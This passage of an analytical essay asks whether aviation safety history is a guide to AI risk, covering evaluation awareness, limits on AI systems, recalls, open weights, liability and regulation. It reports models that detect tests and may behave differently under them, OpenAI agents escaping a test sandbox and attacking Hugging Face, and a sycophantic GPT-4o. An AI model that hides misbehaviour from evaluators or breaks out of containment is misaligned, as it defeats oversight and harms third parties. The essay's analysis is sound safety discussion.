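*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of chats and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation, and scored the record by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

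The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment would give 1. The 12 models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Some of Anthropic's improvement may be due to model size, because its oldest model in the comparison was also its smallest.

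Li and colleagues found that all the models beat chance at spotting tests, but the comparisons between models are less certain because scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in a record. Every judge thought one Claude model's replies looked most like real use. The study also measured only whether models can spot a test when asked. A model might never consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or might consider it and behave the same way.

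There is some evidence that models consider whether they are being tested even when nobody asks them to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning being tested in 20% of cases to 80% during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer of each model.

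The nearest engineering parallel to an AI model that behaves differently when tested is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. People wrote that software to cheat, but an AI model could develop such behavior without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to rule out.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an ordinary, if important, engineering problem, because testers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to catch deception. They are partly right. Researchers have weakened the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and observed how the model's behaviour changed, which is impossible with a human suspect. Developers can also take real conversations and have a new model write the last reply, so that the test looks like ordinary use. This works better for chats than for long tasks in which an agent could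 do real damage.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real. Overall, though, evaluation awareness makes AI more dangerous than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because the tests companies use to decide whether to release a model become harder to trust.

### Recipes without much theory

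Engineers can now often calculate how fast a crack will grow. A common formula is da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where a is the crack's length and N is the number of times the load is applied. ΔK measures how much the stress near the crack's tip varies with each load, and C and m come from tests on the material. For aluminium alloys, m is often between 3 and 4, so doubling the load makes a crack of a given length grow about 8 to 16 times as fast. Airlines can use this to schedule inspections before a crack becomes dangerous.

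AI developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not which dangerous abilities or habits it will acquire. They also can't list everything a general-purpose model should and shouldn't do and then test the model against that list, whereas the Air Registration Board could test whether an aircraft cabin withstood twice its working pressure.

Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but couldn't predict what a new one would do. *Reflections on safety* makes the milder claim that nobody can reliably predict the risks of general-purpose models without understanding them better, and it recommends investing much more in designs that can be proved safe.

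This difference makes AI more dangerous, but the older engineers knew less than we might assume. De Havilland designed the Comet before the crack-growth formula was developed in the early 1960s, and its designers underestimated the stress near the windows. A written specification can also be wrong, as it was for MCAS, which worked as designed.

The best reply is that engineers can limit the damage from a system they don't fully understand. Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways to do this, such as shutting a system off automatically and giving it access only to what it needs for its job. Boeing's fail-safe design for the 707 limited the damage from a crack. Uber made its test car much safer without knowing why the software had mislabelled Elaine Herzberg.

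This reply is weak because an AI system, unlike a crack, may search for a way around whatever is meant to stop it. OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Limits on AI are still useful, but developers need to test them against a system that may be trying to get past them.

### Harm without wreckage

When an airliner crashes, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that harm is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product in transport but very hard to trace in social media, where researchers still disagree about how much damage recommendation algorithms do. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

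When a chatbot encourages someone to make a bad decision, there is no broken part to examine, and the person might have made the same decision anyway. Widespread, moderate harm from AI is therefore more likely to persist than a fault in an aircraft.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the harms in the older cases could be disputed too. Estimates of deaths in the Pinto ranged from 27 to 900, and in 1974 the American regulator found too little evidence to open an investigation. AI companies can store what their models were asked and what the models did, so they usually have better records than the Comet's investigators, who had to wait for the navy to raise wreckage from the seabed. But outsiders can learn from those records only if the company shares them, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR's researchers found most informative.

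### What a company can take back

Most people use the leading AI models through a company's computers, so the company can replace a faulty model for everyone at once. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it. Samsung, by contrast, had to recall millions of phones from its customers.

Stopping can also be cheaper with AI, so in this respect AI is safer than the comparison suggests. When BOAC grounded its Comets, it had aircraft it couldn't use. An AI company can often switch its customers back to its previous model, which most of them will find nearly as good.

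Although a company can withdraw a faulty model quickly, it can also release a bad update to all its users in a day, faster than Boeing could deliver aircraft. Switching off the model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as breaking into another company's systems. Managers may also test less carefully if they think they can reverse a mistake.

None of this helps once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train it further to remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall every copy. Theft has the same result, and Anthropic gave this as one reason for delaying its next model.

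Yann LeCun, then at Meta, defended open release in a 2023 TIME interview. He said open models had been available for several years without causing the massive disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered diseases that people feared. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting models to a few companies would concentrate power and deprive defenders of useful tools. These are reasonable arguments that release can be worth the risk. But a company can't recall weights once it has published them, so it should want much stronger evidence before publishing them than before updating a model it can withdraw.

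### Who pays for a failure

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often made industries less safe, and mention American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. They think this happened because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and that it stops once regulation makes companies pay.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of safety and commercial success going together. Waymo was cautious and led the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to close in 2025, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit after the Tempe crash. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these results.

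That may well be true, but a handful of companies is a small sample, and Uber's cars were already far behind Waymo's before the crash. Much of Cruise's punishment came from a regulator, which revoked its licence. American AI companies don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator can't punish them in the same way.

Customers may not punish AI companies for safety failures either. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a July 2025 headline reporting that xAI's chatbot Grok had won a US Department of Defense contract, while its most advanced version was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. One contract proves little about the whole market, but an airline would be very unlikely to order an aircraft with a comparably serious fault that hadn't been fixed.

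The people harmed may not be customers. Elaine Herzberg had no contract with Uber, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. They or their families can sue, but liability works only when the company can pay for the damage. A company that causes damage worth ten times its assets can pay at most a tenth of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that bankruptcy would be little consolation if a company "might take down civilization with it". AI companies therefore have much the same incentives as other manufacturers to prevent ordinary accidents, but far too little incentive to prevent the worst ones.

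Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating leading AI companies. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability law might apply to them.

### No certificate, and almost no grounding

Aviation regulators certify aircraft before use and can ground them, and accident investigators don't answer to the manufacturer. The rules for AI provide much less oversight.

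| | American aviation | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official approval before release | Required | Not required for general-purpose models | Not required | Not required |
| Who looks into failures | The NTSB | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | The developer, which must report serious incidents to the state | The company and an auditor it hires |
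| Power to stop use | The FAA can ground a type | The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing | None | None |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest any of these systems comes to the power to ground aircraft. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot in September was still in training.

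A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest AI developers publish their safety policies, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws should help outsiders learn about incidents, but neither lets the state order a developer to stop using a model.

The White House accord relies on companies to check themselves. Its six signatories promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the accord fills a single page. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their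 controls by 31 January 2027.

An outside auditor is somewhat better than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, since the auditor will presumably have other clients. But the AI company still chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has promised to read the findings.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments should mostly regulate how people use AI. For example, an AI system in an aircraft already has to meet aviation's safety standards. This approach addresses the worry about AI in aircraft and other regulated products, but it does much less about a general-purpose model that causes harm inside the company developing it or through someone else's computer network.

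Stronger powers wouldn't guarantee better decisions. The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash but chose not to. After the second, it helped that other countries had their own regulators, several of which grounded the plane before the FAA did. The European Commission could likewise restrict an American AI model, at least for users in Europe. Overall, weak regulation makes AI more dangerous than the comparison suggests, because fewer people can stop a company that wants to ignore a warning.

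### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI will become safe the way jet aircraft did, through decades of careful improvement. In a TIME interview, he said warnings about superintelligence were like imagining in 1960 that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope it didn't blow up.

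The Comet 4 opened the first transatlantic jet service in 1958. De Havilland had tested the first Comet, but one of the tests made the cabin look much safer than it was. After the Elba crash, engineers improved the aircraft in many ways but didn't strengthen the cabin, and another Comet soon broke up.

LeCun is right that airliners became extremely safe and that nobody needed a complete theory of flight safety before building them. He has also acknowledged, in a remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and planes did. TIME added a note to its interview with him saying that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

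Learning from the Comet crashes took a grounding, a government laboratory, a navy that could recover the wreckage and a public report that competitors could read. It also required that each failure kill only the people on board. LeCun's comparison fits AI failures that are visible and limited, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who is worried about a failure that would end the process of learning from failures.

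LeCun has also argued that it is too early to worry. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. But Frank Whittle filed his patent for a turbojet in January 1930, and a jet aircraft flew nine years later.

More importantly, this argument depends on LeCun's view that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI. He still held that view in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he said the field needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, engineers may have time to design something safer, such as the systems he proposes with built-in objectives they can't violate. If he is wrong, AI companies are closer to where aviation was in 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, than to where it was in 1930.

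### What the comparison can still support

The older disasters are a poor guide to how an AI system will fail or how many people it might kill. They can't show whether AI will become as safe as air travel or end in catastrophe. AI may offer fewer survivable failures to learn from than air travel did, and no aircraft or car could have caused a catastrophe on the scale feared from AI.

These disasters are a better guide to what people do when a warning is unclear and stopping is expensive. An AI company's managers have to judge a strange test result much as NASA's managers had to judge a damaged O-ring. The AI managers usually know less about why their system behaves as it does, and they may have less reason to trust a reassuring test. If experienced engineers and regulators misread warnings about machines they understood better, AI companies will probably misread some too.

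Unlike de Havilland, AI companies can often go back to an earlier model that millions of people have already used. This is much safer than releasing a repaired version of the failed model, unless someone has found the cause of the failure and properly tested the repair.
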